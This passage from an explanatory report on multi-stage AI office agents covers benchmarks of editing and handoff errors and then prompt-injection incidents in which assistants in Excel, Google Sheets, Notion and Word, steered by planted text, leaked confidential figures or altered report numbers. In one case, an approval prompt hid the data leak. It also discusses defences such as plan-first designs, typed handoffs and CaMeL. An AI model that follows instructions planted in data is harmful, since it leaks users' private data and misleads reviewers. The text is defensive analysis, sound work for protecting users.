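
More material made the results worse. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 with files of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 with files of about 10,000 tokens. Each test also included related documents that the model didn't need, and removing them raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. An agent that keeps every portal page in its context likewise carries a lot of irrelevant text into the memo stage.

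The benchmark resembles only part of the invoice task. It has no browser, and few office workflows restructure the same file 20 times. The models in the main experiment also had to output the complete file after each edit, whereas a spreadsheet command that writes to row 14 leaves row 13 unchanged. The benchmark most closely matches work on a text file that several tools rewrite in turn, or a memo that the employee keeps asking the agent to revise. In a memo, the model might change a figure while shortening a paragraph, and nothing would recalculate the figure or flag the change.

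### Better editing tools

Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 edits, the models scored an average of 6 points lower with the tools than without them. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 without tools and 68.3 with them, and GPT 4.1 fell from 49.5 to 40.4. The models processed two to five times as much input when they had the tools, and they often used them to write out whole files again. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45 percent of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10 percent.

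One objection is that rewriting a file through a tool carries much the same risk as printing it in full. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tools that change only one passage, which commercial agents have. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's edit tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI's Codex applies a patch. The tool also has to suit the model. Willison relays a report that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 misuse the editing tool of another company's agent, although older Claude models did not.

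Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was basic. In a May 15 follow-up, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), they describe the benchmark as a stress test and write that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. The post includes no measurements of such a system, so it doesn't show how much of the loss would remain.

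*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a writing agent that protects the rest of a manuscript by changing only a small, marked part. The agent keeps a change only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. When facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the draft with limited edits in all 16 pairs they compared. But in a separate test with a model proposing the changes, only 84.9 percent of the accepted ones fully fixed the intended fault, so a limited edit can still be wrong.

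*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests whether commercial agents can edit Office files without damaging the rest of the file. It compares WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex on 50 easy tasks. Each agent failed at least one task that another passed. On several tasks, Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check. In a budget, the missing 10 points could reflect a trivial formatting problem or a broken formula, so a user can't tell from the score alone whether the file is safe to use.

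The DELEGATE-52 scores are from April 2026, and no scores for newer models appear to be public. Models were improving quickly, from 14.7 for the study's version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for its version of GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later. The 25 percent loss was measured on the best models of spring 2026 with basic tools or none, and a current office agent would probably do better.

### Visible and silent errors

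DELEGATE-52 measures the damage but doesn't follow individual mistakes. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted known faults in a chain of calculations in which each stage uses the result of an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out all the stages, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. *OrchestraBench* then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application, which went from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

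The experiment included five kinds of fault, with 30 runs of each kind in both versions. The invoice examples in the table are illustrations and were not part of the experiment.

| Fault | A similar fault in the invoice task | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | A portal doesn't load | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous delegation | A sub-agent has to find "the hosting cost," with no month given | 30% | 40% |
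| Polluted context | The notes list 1,840.00 as Northgate's amount | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | Two sub-agents report different amounts for one invoice | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | The agent totals the column before the last invoices arrive | 0% | 0% |

Claude could tell that the tool had returned no result, and it still had the numbers it needed, so it did the calculation by hand. Polluted context gives a model no such signal, because the number is of the right kind and in the right place, and the next calculation runs normally. The total after a premature action also looks like any other. A conflict between two outputs is easier to notice in principle, but once a stage passes on only one of the values, later stages have nothing to compare it with.

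Retrying didn't help with these three faults. The bad input was still there, so the agent made the same mistake and only took longer to finish. The pattern was similar in Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, except that Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10 percent of runs.

Chen and colleagues also planted one early fault in chains of three to seven stages and counted how many later stages it corrupted. Tool errors corrupted no later stages at any chain length. The other four faults corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in three-stage chains and 4.67 in seven-stage chains. Three of these, polluted context, conflicting outputs and premature action, corrupted every later stage each time.

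Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from the design. If each stage has to use the previous result, a wrong number will reach the end unless something corrects it. Real workflows have more branches. A wrong Northgate amount changes the hosting comparison and the overall total, but not the paragraph about office supplies. The experiment also used short arithmetic prompts and one model simulating every stage, with no web pages or spreadsheets. It supports the distinction between visible and silent errors, but its percentages don't apply to office work.

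Chen and colleagues also tested what helps an agent recover from faults. When they told the model to find and correct anomalies, it recovered from 8 percent of the faults other than tool errors, about the same as with no special instruction. When they also gave it the trusted value from the previous stage, it recovered from 67 percent. Supplying that value comes close to giving away the answer, so 67 percent is not an estimate of how well a real checker would work. The 8 percent result is more informative, and for the invoice task it suggests that "double-check the spreadsheet" is a weak instruction unless the agent goes back to the invoices.

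A visible error can also become a silent one. If Northgate's portal doesn't load, the agent can retry, but it can't work out the November invoice amount by hand as Claude did with the missing sum. If it enters October's 1,320.00 instead, the spreadsheet will contain a plausible number and no sign that the page failed to load. Marking the cell "portal unavailable" is less convenient, but it keeps the problem visible until someone can fix it.

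Similar differences appear in the values agents pass to their tools. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes agents make when they fill in the parameters of a tool call, the settings and values the tool needs. In one example, a user asks about Australia and the tool accepts only country abbreviations. An agent that enters "Australia" gets an error, but one that enters "US" gets a normal-looking answer about the wrong country.

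Xiong and colleagues call the second mistake task deviation. They also found cases where a model left out a needed parameter, invented a parameter name, used the wrong format or added a restriction the user had not asked for. An added restriction is harder to notice than an invented name, which usually stops the call. If the agent limits a portal search to two results and Northgate has three invoices, the search succeeds but leaves out one invoice.

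To find the causes, Xiong and colleagues altered the users' requests, the tool instructions and the data that tools returned. GPT-3.5-Turbo made task-deviation errors in about 58 percent of cases when they removed one value from the request, and in 18 to 20 percent when they changed the labels or format of the returned data. The models are several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The tasks do resemble the browser and spreadsheet stages in that a portal's search form and a command to write a cell both need the right values in the right fields. Requests also still commonly leave out details, such as whether "November invoices" refers to the invoice date or the due date.

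### When later agents correct an error

In some chains, later models repair silent errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models write in turn about a topic such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. Each model received the original request and everything the earlier models had written. The study included 500 chains, half with two models and half with three.

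Jamshidi and colleagues divided each text into single factual claims and scored them for hallucination, meaning plausible content that is false or lacks support. The score combines a comparison with reference facts and the judgment of a language model. They then matched claims from one text to the next to see what had become of them:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
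| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was almost five times as common as amplification. From the first handoff to the second, the correction rate rose from 31.8 to 38.6 percent and the amplification rate fell from 8.9 to 5.6 percent. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

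Part of that improvement may come from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for the first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's is identical to the average for the third, so the models appear to have always written in the same order in the main runs, with the best-scoring model last. A separate comparison changed the order. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Revising an earlier text therefore seems to help even with the same model, though less than the main result suggests.

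The repairs also slightly lowered factual accuracy in the three-model chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, as models removed correct details along with wrong ones. Errors were more common in texts that had moved away from the original request. They were also more common on topics such as black holes and the Roman Empire than on photosynthesis. The paper's setup includes chains of five and seven models and deliberately planted errors, but it reports figures only for the shorter chains and for errors that arose naturally.

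This experiment resembles the memo stage more than the spreadsheet stage. The models could correct a claim about photosynthesis because they had learned the subject in training, but no model has learned what Northgate charged in November. A model revising the memo may detect a percentage that doesn't match the two amounts beside it, but if the wrong amount was already in the sheet, all three numbers will agree. Revision could even make a correct memo worse. If Northgate really did charge 1,840.00 because of a one-time migration fee, a model asked to shorten the memo might drop the mention of the fee and leave the director with an unexplained 39 percent rise.

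The results are compatible with those of *OrchestraBench*. In both, a later stage can correct an error if it has another source for the right answer. For common facts, that source may be the model's training, but for a private amount it has to be the invoice or another record, such as a bank statement.

### Uncertainty lost at a handoff

Sometimes the first stage has evidence that a value may be wrong but doesn't pass that evidence to the next stage. Suppose Northgate's invoice is a blurry scan and the second digit could be a 4 or an 8. The browser agent chooses 8 and passes on 1,840.00. In the spreadsheet, nothing distinguishes that number from one read from a clear invoice.

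*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this problem. It defines an uncertainty signal as any recorded quantity that a later user or program treats as evidence of uncertainty, such as the probability a model gave to each word, disagreement between several attempts, or a warning that a search found too little. Such a signal often starts inside the model or in one part of the software, and to be useful later it has to reach the next component in a form that component can use. If it gets lost between two components, a human review at the end cannot restore it.

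In their example, an assistant answers questions about company purchasing rules. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop. The assistant searches the rules but finds little about contractors. The software can use this signal to search again. If the second search finds nothing better, it can warn the employee that the rules it found seem incomplete and recommend a human review. The employee then knows that information is missing, which is more useful than a general warning that the answer may be wrong.

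A signal can also lose its meaning when software combines it with others. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident about 23 invoice amounts and 55 percent confident about Northgate's. The average is 97 percent, but if these confidence levels are accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 amounts are right is only about 44 percent. The reviewer needs to know which row is doubtful, and the average doesn't show that.

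Handoffs can lose other information in the same way. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tests groups of agents with different roles on simulated company workflows. In its case studies, one agent often asked another to do a job without passing on the information it needed. Some agents also handed over work too early. One requested a quality test before creating the branch of the software project that the test required. The setup resembles a chain of separate browser, spreadsheet and writing agents, although some of the tasks involve software development. The case studies show how these failures happen but don't give a rate for office handoffs.

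A handoff record can keep the evidence together with the value. For Northgate's invoice, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Value and meaning | 1,840.00 US dollars, total including tax | Prevents comparisons between different kinds of amounts |
| Source address | The page for invoice NH-2071 on Northgate's portal | Lets the reviewer open the original |
| Quoted text and image | "Total due: 1,840.00," with a picture of that line | Lets the reviewer check the reading directly |
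| Time of reading | November 30, 2:05 p.m. | Shows which version the agent saw if the page changes |
| Confidence and reason | Low; second digit may be 4 or 8 | Tells the reviewer where to look first |
| Status | Read, missing or conflicting | Keeps a failed page or a disagreement visible |

The picture is important because a model that misreads 1,480.00 as 1,840.00 will probably write the wrong number in both the value field and the quotation. When an invoice contains selectable text, ordinary software can copy the line instead. Later stages should be able to display the quoted text but should not follow any instructions in it, since someone may have planted them in the page.

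Xia and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that language models are often overconfident, so their confidence values also need some caution. Low values are useful for choosing which rows to check first, but a high value is a poor reason to skip a row, especially for payments. The value may also cover only one kind of error. For example, the agent could be right about every digit on an invoice from the wrong month.

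*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) describes a stricter system for scientific data. AI agents used the notebook to record two studies, one of a layered material and one of a coating. Every stored value had to come from a program that read the original data file or from a formula on the server, so the agents could not type in raw numbers. A separate script then recalculated the stored numbers from the original files. The notebook still lacked one link, between the file with a fitted result and the scan it came from, although the file named the scan.

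A similar rule could work for invoices that portals offer as structured data or PDFs with selectable text. Software would extract the amount, and a spreadsheet formula would calculate the change from October. The model could still choose the wrong invoice or match it to the wrong vendor, but it couldn't swap two digits while copying. Scanned invoices are harder because a model or character-recognition software has to read the image, and either can misread it.

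The second handoff also has to include the record. If the memo agent receives only "hosting, up 39 percent," the spreadsheet's warning about the blurry digit won't reach the memo. The memo could instead link to row 14 and mark the increase as unconfirmed until someone has checked the invoice.

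## Incident reports of injected text reaching spreadsheets and documents

Handoffs can pass on prompt injections as well as ordinary mistakes. Suppose an item description on Northgate's invoice contains planted text. The browser agent copies the description into the budget sheet along with the amount. The text has no effect at this stage, so anyone watching would see only an agent copying an invoice. Later, when the model reads the sheet to compare November with October, it may treat the description as an instruction and change a cell or put a false sentence in the memo.

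Since late 2025, security researchers have demonstrated attacks like this on several commercial products. Most of the spreadsheet cases come from PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security problems on behalf of the businesses that use them.

### Claude for Excel

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack on Claude for Excel that the company documented on November 18, 2025, when the add-in was in private beta. In the staged scenario, a user had a workbook with a confidential financial model. For an industry comparison, they copied a table of growth statistics from an outside source into a separate sheet. The table contained planted text that a person looking at the sheet would not notice.

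The text had no effect until the user asked Claude to summarize the model against the industry figures and make a visualization. Claude then treated the planted text as part of the task and prepared an edit that would make Excel send a summary of the confidential figures to the testers' server.

Claude asked for permission first. In a prompt titled "Add visualization", it accurately described the edit as setting a cell range, but nothing in the prompt showed that the edit would send data out of the company. Once Claude made the edit, revenue projections and operating margins appeared in the server's log. Excel's own warnings about outside connections did not appear in this setup.

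In some runs, Claude also removed the evidence by accident. It looked at the cell before the outside content had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong, and replaced the cell's contents with an ordinary chart. Someone reviewing only the final workbook would have seen no sign of the leak.

By the time PromptArmor retested the add-in on November 24, after the public beta release, Anthropic had expanded the warning for edits that could contact the internet and made Claude Opus 4.5 the default model. The new model was much more resistant to the attack, though not immune. The attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which users could choose instead. The warning did not always appear, and it could leave out part of what the edit contained. PromptArmor suspects that a language model controlled when the warning appeared, which would explain the inconsistency.

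Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude for Excel*, now lists the types of function that trigger a confirmation, including those that fetch outside data, run code or access files. A program can apply a fixed list every time, whereas a model has to detect the danger in each case. The guidance there is also to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, and not with vendor files or data imports. That is hard to follow in the invoice task, where all 24 new rows come from vendors.

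Models have also become more resistant to injected instructions. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08 percent of attacks on its browser agent succeed in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. Those tests combine techniques already known to work, so the figure may not hold for new ones, and it does not apply directly to the Excel add-in.

### Similar failures in other products

The spreadsheet assistant from Ramp, a financial software company, edited workbooks without asking for approval. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a staged test in which the user again added outside growth statistics to a workbook with a confidential model and asked for a comparison. The assistant immediately made the harmful edit. PromptArmor reported the problem on February 19, 2026, and Ramp fixed it on March 16.

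The Claude user could have refused, but nothing in the prompt suggested a reason to. The result was the same in both products. PromptArmor reports that Anthropic's warning has since displayed the full formula that Claude would insert.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reports that in Notion AI, the assistant in the document app Notion, an edit took effect before the user had answered the prompt about it. Notion fixed this in January 2026. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes how a planted instruction could lead ChatGPT to run a script that copied 12 workbooks, because the setting that required approval for edits did not cover scripts.

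PromptArmor published the ChatGPT report on May 27, 2026, after 19 days in which OpenAI had sent only an automated reply. A member of OpenAI's security team then wrote on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, that the company had missed the report because of a gap in its process. The employee added that OpenAI had since removed the model's ability to generate these scripts and was reconsidering how it isolates the feature from the rest of the user's account.

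OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, advises users to review changed cells before relying on them, but it doesn't mention prompt injection. Reviewing changed cells would not reveal a script that copied a workbook without changing it.

### Why spreadsheets are exposed

People paste tables from websites into spreadsheets, open templates from vendors and import data from other software. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* points out that some of those imports include fields in which customers, vendors or job applicants can write whatever they like. In the invoice task, a vendor controls the item descriptions and payment notes as well as the amounts.

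Some formulas also contact the internet. They have ordinary uses, such as fetching exchange rates, but their requests can carry data from the workbook, and the spreadsheet may send each request as soon as the formula is in the cell. Changing one cell can therefore have an effect outside the workbook, which is rarely true of changing one sentence in a memo.

Few people read every cell in a spreadsheet. The 24 invoices alone fill at least 96 cells, and a budget with several years of history has thousands. Most readers look at the totals and a few rows they know. A cell also normally displays the result of its formula, so even a careful reader may not see what the formula does.

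Imported cells were a security problem long before AI assistants. If someone types a formula into a web form and a colleague later opens the exported answers in a spreadsheet, the program may run the formula. The usual remedy is to import the cells as plain text. This does little against prompt injection, because an assistant can follow instructions planted in a plain-text cell and write a working formula elsewhere.

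PromptArmor makes a similar comparison with macros, the small programs inside Office files that attackers have used for decades. Companies learned to block macros in files from the internet, but those controls detect code, and a planted instruction is written in ordinary language. Restricting what a workbook can do is more useful. PromptArmor advises administrators to limit the features that contact outside servers, which blocks that route even if the model follows a planted instruction.

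Attackers can also combine conventional software flaws with AI assistants. In March 2026, Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw that it rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. According to TechRadar's *'Fascinating' Microsoft Excel flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026), Excel failed to neutralize harmful content in a file, which could then direct the Copilot assistant to send data out. Viewing the file in the preview pane was enough to trigger the attack.

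### From one document to the next

Planted text can do damage without sending any data out. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), by the researcher Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Copilot in Word that starts when an employee uses an outside document containing planted text as source material for a financial report. Copilot changes the company's own figures in the draft and copies the planted text into it. If a colleague later bases another report on that one, the same thing can happen without the original document.

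In the invoice task, the employee might give the agent November's memo as a model for December's. If the November memo contained planted text, the December figures could change even if every portal was clean in December. A provenance record that went back only one step would be little help, because it would list the source as a memo from the company's own finance department.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. A new editing feature in April stopped the original version of the attack, but within a week he had a different version working. In July, Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. He published his account on July 28 but withheld the text of the attack because no robust fix for this class of problem was available. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, was unsurprised that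 the problem had not been fixed in the 144 days since Måløy's report.

A figure changed in this way is a silent error, like the misread 1,840.00. A reviewer who compares the memo with the sheet, and the sheet with the invoices, can catch it without knowing whether a misreading or an attack caused it. Checking for suspicious network activity would not help, because the change doesn't produce any.

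On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs, the research group of a network security company, published three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. In one of them, Copilot put confidential information into a new file, and Microsoft's background processing of that file sent the information to an outside server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, this worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The employee did not have to open the email, click anything or approve an action. Microsoft had fixed all three vulnerabilities by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

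This complicates the advice to have an agent save its work as a draft. A draft is a safe place to stop only if creating, saving and previewing it don't contact anything outside the company.

### What an approval prompt has to do

The failures in Claude for Excel, Notion AI and ChatGPT for Google Sheets suggest that a review point must show what an action will actually do, come before the action takes effect, and cover every kind of action that could have the same effect.

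Showing the effect takes more than naming the action. Suppose planted text in Northgate's invoice leads the agent to add a chart that would send the budget to an outside server. The prompt could describe this edit in several ways:

| What the prompt shows | What the employee can tell from it |
|---|---|
| "Add chart to budget" | The sheet will change |
| The cell and the complete formula | The edit involves a web address, if the employee can read formulas |
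| "This edit sends data from the budget to an outside website," with the address and the data | Information will leave the company |

The complete formula is much better than the label and may be all a security specialist needs, but a finance employee is more likely to understand the third version. The software should derive that description from the edit itself, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may also describe the edit in the attacker's terms. When an edit only changes a number, the prompt should show the old value, the new value and the source.

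The application has to ask for approval before the edit takes effect. Until the person answers, it must not save the edit, calculate it or load anything the edit refers to. A live preview can break this rule, since displaying the result may be enough to contact the outside server. If the person says no, the application should be able to discard the edit without having to undo anything.

The third requirement is easier to meet if the developer defines the stop by what an action does. A rule that covers "edits" can miss scripts, web searches and features the company adds later. Covering anything that sends data out, runs code or changes existing records makes such gaps less likely. The stop button needs to work on these actions too. In PromptArmor's test of ChatGPT for Google Sheets, pressing it did not halt a script that had already started.

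A prompt that meets all three requirements gives the person a fair chance to refuse, but they may not read it. Companies can rely less on the prompt if the workflow also limits what outside text can influence.

### Staged attacks and real ones

These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often it causes real harm. PromptArmor chose the products, wrote the planted text and acted as the user. It sells monitoring for this kind of risk, and its reports on Ramp and Notion end by advertising that service. The reports also omit how many attempts failed before one worked.

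The staged user's request can also make an attack easier. In the ChatGPT test, as a Hacker News reader objected, the user told the assistant to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. People do make requests like that, but the test is weaker evidence of the risk to someone who asks only for a comparison. The Claude test is more convincing because its user asked for a summary and a visualization and never mentioned instructions in the data. Ramp, Notion and OpenAI all changed their products after the reports, as Anthropic had done, which is also good evidence that the weaknesses were real.

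Some evidence of planted instructions comes from outside such tests. Google searched an archive of the public web for known types of attack and found mostly experiments and pranks by individual website authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites. A search of public pages would miss vendor portals behind a login, private emails and workbooks.

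In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a real example that closely resembles the invoice task. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* explains that the instruction told the assistant to list changing a vendor's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee who followed the summary could then have wired money to the attacker. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes. For that approval to help, the reviewer needs to confirm the new account with the vendor through a known phone number, because the attacker wrote the email and shaped the assistant's summary of it.

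## Designs that keep web content from steering later stages

The model may already have treated planted text as an instruction by the time an approval prompt appears, so some designs limit what such text can affect. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

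The invoice task meets all three conditions when its stages are joined. Vendors write the item descriptions and notes on their portals, so the portals supply untrusted content. The workbook contains the private data, which can leave through a web request, a form, an email or a formula that contacts the internet. If the stages are kept separate, an agent that reads portals but can't open the workbook can't leak the budget, and a spreadsheet assistant that never receives outside text has no planted instruction to follow.

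According to Willison, vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data takes out. Users who combine tools from different sources don't get this protection, because no vendor controls the combination. Willison also distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

Using a separate tool for each stage helps only if the handoffs don't pass on planted text. The portals themselves hold private data, such as past invoices and bank details, so a logged-in browser agent may meet all three conditions before it opens the spreadsheet.

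### Trust zones and crossings

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several browsers with built-in agents and traced the problems to poor isolation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into trust zones, which are areas whose data should not mix freely. The zones are the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, each website the person uses, and the wider internet. Four kinds of crossing between them matter:

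| Crossing | Example in the invoice task | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters the context | The agent reads Northgate's item description | The model follows a planted instruction |
| Private data enters the context | The agent opens the budget in an online spreadsheet | The model can repeat the data elsewhere |
| The context changes a website | The agent fills in a form on a portal | An unwanted change to the user's account |
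| Data leaves the context | The agent opens a web address or sends an email | A leak |

The first crossing is enough to put a false statement in the memo. The first and last crossings together can leak the conversation, and also the budget if private data has entered the context.

One of Trail of Bits' proposals extends the same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website's code from accessing another website's data. Once the agent's context contains material from one site, the agent may send requests only to that site, and if material from a second site enters the context, it may send none. An agent that had read Northgate's portal could not then open the next vendor's, so the company would need a new session for each portal.

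*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that separating websites is both too strict and too loose. Many legitimate tasks move data between sites, and an attacker can cause a leak within a single site, for example by getting the agent to post account details in a public comment.

### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so any page can influence everything that follows. In a plan-first design, a model writes the whole plan from the user's request and a description of the available tools, before the workflow opens any page. For the invoices, the plan might be:

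1. Open each of the eight portals and collect the invoices dated November.
2. Extract the vendor, invoice number, date and amount from each.
3. Write these values in the November sheet.
4. Calculate the differences from October.
5. Draft a memo and save it in the finance folder.

Ordinary software then carries out the plan. If a portal contains a planted request to email the budget, the request has no effect, because no step sends an email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes this limit and concludes that planted text cannot add an action to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Plan approval alone doesn't give this protection, since an ordinary agent can depart from an approved plan after reading a page.

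The planner has to anticipate what the pages will look like. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried the design on agents that operate desktop programs. The plans averaged about 40 branches, for situations such as a cookie notice covering the page. Plans for simpler tests, in which agents used well-defined tools such as "send email," had about four.

The agents lost much of their usefulness. Of 109 tasks that an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, the plan-first version solved 28 percent on the first attempt and 57 percent in at least one of five attempts. Even with five attempts, it solved only 4 of the 13 spreadsheet tasks. These models date from 2025, and better planners did better in the study, so current models would probably lose less.

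A page can also push the run into the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent followed the plan, clicked on the advertisement and landed on a site the attackers had chosen. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably prevent this.

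### A reader without tools, and a typed handoff

Willison proposed a design in 2023 in which one model, the planner, plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted content, such as the text of an invoice, while a second model, the reader, sees that content but has no tools. The planner can refer to "the amount on invoice 1" without seeing the amount, much as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell. If text planted in an invoice takes over the reader model, that model can return a wrong answer but can't send an email or edit the budget.

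Sometimes the model that acts needs the value itself, for instance to decide whether a price rise deserves a paragraph. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows the reader to return certain types of data, but no free text. This is a typed handoff. For Northgate's invoice, it could look like this:

| Field | What the handoff accepts | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
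| Vendor | One of the company's eight suppliers | Northgate Hosting |
| Invoice number | Two letters, a hyphen and four digits | NH-2071 |
| Date | A date in November | November 3 |
| Amount | A number from 0 to 20,000 | 1,480.00 |
| One-time charge | Yes or no | No |

The reader opens the invoice and returns the five fields. A program then tests each one and writes the row only if all five pass. Otherwise, it shows the employee the reason.

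The item description might contain a planted request to add a sentence praising Northgate to the memo. The reader may well follow it, but none of the fields can hold a sentence. If the request is instead to write Northgate's name in capitals, the program rejects NORTHGATE HOSTING because the supplier list doesn't contain that spelling.

The company may still want the item description in the budget. Software can copy it there as plain text without showing it to the model that acts. But if the memo model later reads the whole sheet, it will read the planted text too. The memo stage should therefore receive only the typed columns. The memo then can't explain the rise as a "migration fee" unless someone has added a field for that, which is a real drawback in a document meant to explain costs.

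The typed handoff doesn't protect against a planted false amount. If hidden text on the page states that the total is 1,840.00, the reader may return that number, and it will pass the test just as 1,480.00 would. The test would reject 184,000.00, which is outside the accepted range, but it can't distinguish a false price rise within that range from a real one.

The employee can catch the false amount by comparing the row with the visible invoice. If Northgate has openly billed too much, the row and the invoice will match, and the employee will need the contract or purchase order to catch the overcharge. A change of bank account poses a similar problem, because a false account number can have the right format.

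*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies typed answers to web browsing. Its software hides the parts of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. The agent sees the rest of the page and can ask a reader about a hidden part, specifying whether the answer should be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list.

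In 100 tasks across ten test websites, the three models tested completed about as many tasks as before, while the typical cost per task rose by 5 to 84 percent. The loss is much smaller than with a fully fixed plan because the agent can still look at the trusted parts of the page and adapt.

The reader handles each hidden part in a separate call. For the invoices, this would prevent text on one invoice from changing how the reader interprets the other 23. It wouldn't protect a choice between invoices, though. If the agent asks whether each invoice is the latest, planted text on an old one can produce a false yes. Nikolić and colleagues suggest treating several yes answers as a sign of tampering.

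### Tracking where each value came from

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that combines a fixed plan, a separate reader and provenance tracking. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of little progress toward a robust solution.

In CaMeL, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value has labels recording where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter also labels any new value the program calculates from labeled ones. Before an action such as sending a message, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy.

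Suppose the plan ends by emailing the memo to the finance director. Company policy could require the address to come from the employee's request or the staff directory. If planted text gets a different address into the workflow, that address comes from a portal, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot describes. A typed handoff would have accepted the address because its format is valid.

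The labels have to follow decisions as well as data. If a plan emails a vendor only when spending exceeds 50,000, the email's arrival reveals something about the budget even if the message contains no figures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter missed some of these connections and also treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into longer text.

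Similar systems have the same weakness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the main ones and finds that most control actions well but handle leaks and indirect channels poorly.

### Instructions and data between agents

If the browser, spreadsheet and memo stages have separate agents, protecting each agent individually is not enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a chain of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction.

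The first two agents treated the web content as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as if they came from a user, so the messaging agent planned an extra email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction at the handoff.

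The same could happen if the coordinator asked a memo agent to "write a memo from these results" and pasted in the item descriptions. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose splitting each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and data, which the planner never receives. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Planted content can also stay in an agent's saved conversation, memory or reusable skills and affect a later, unrelated task, as Li, Li and colleagues found in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026).

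### Reviewing models and limits on each stage

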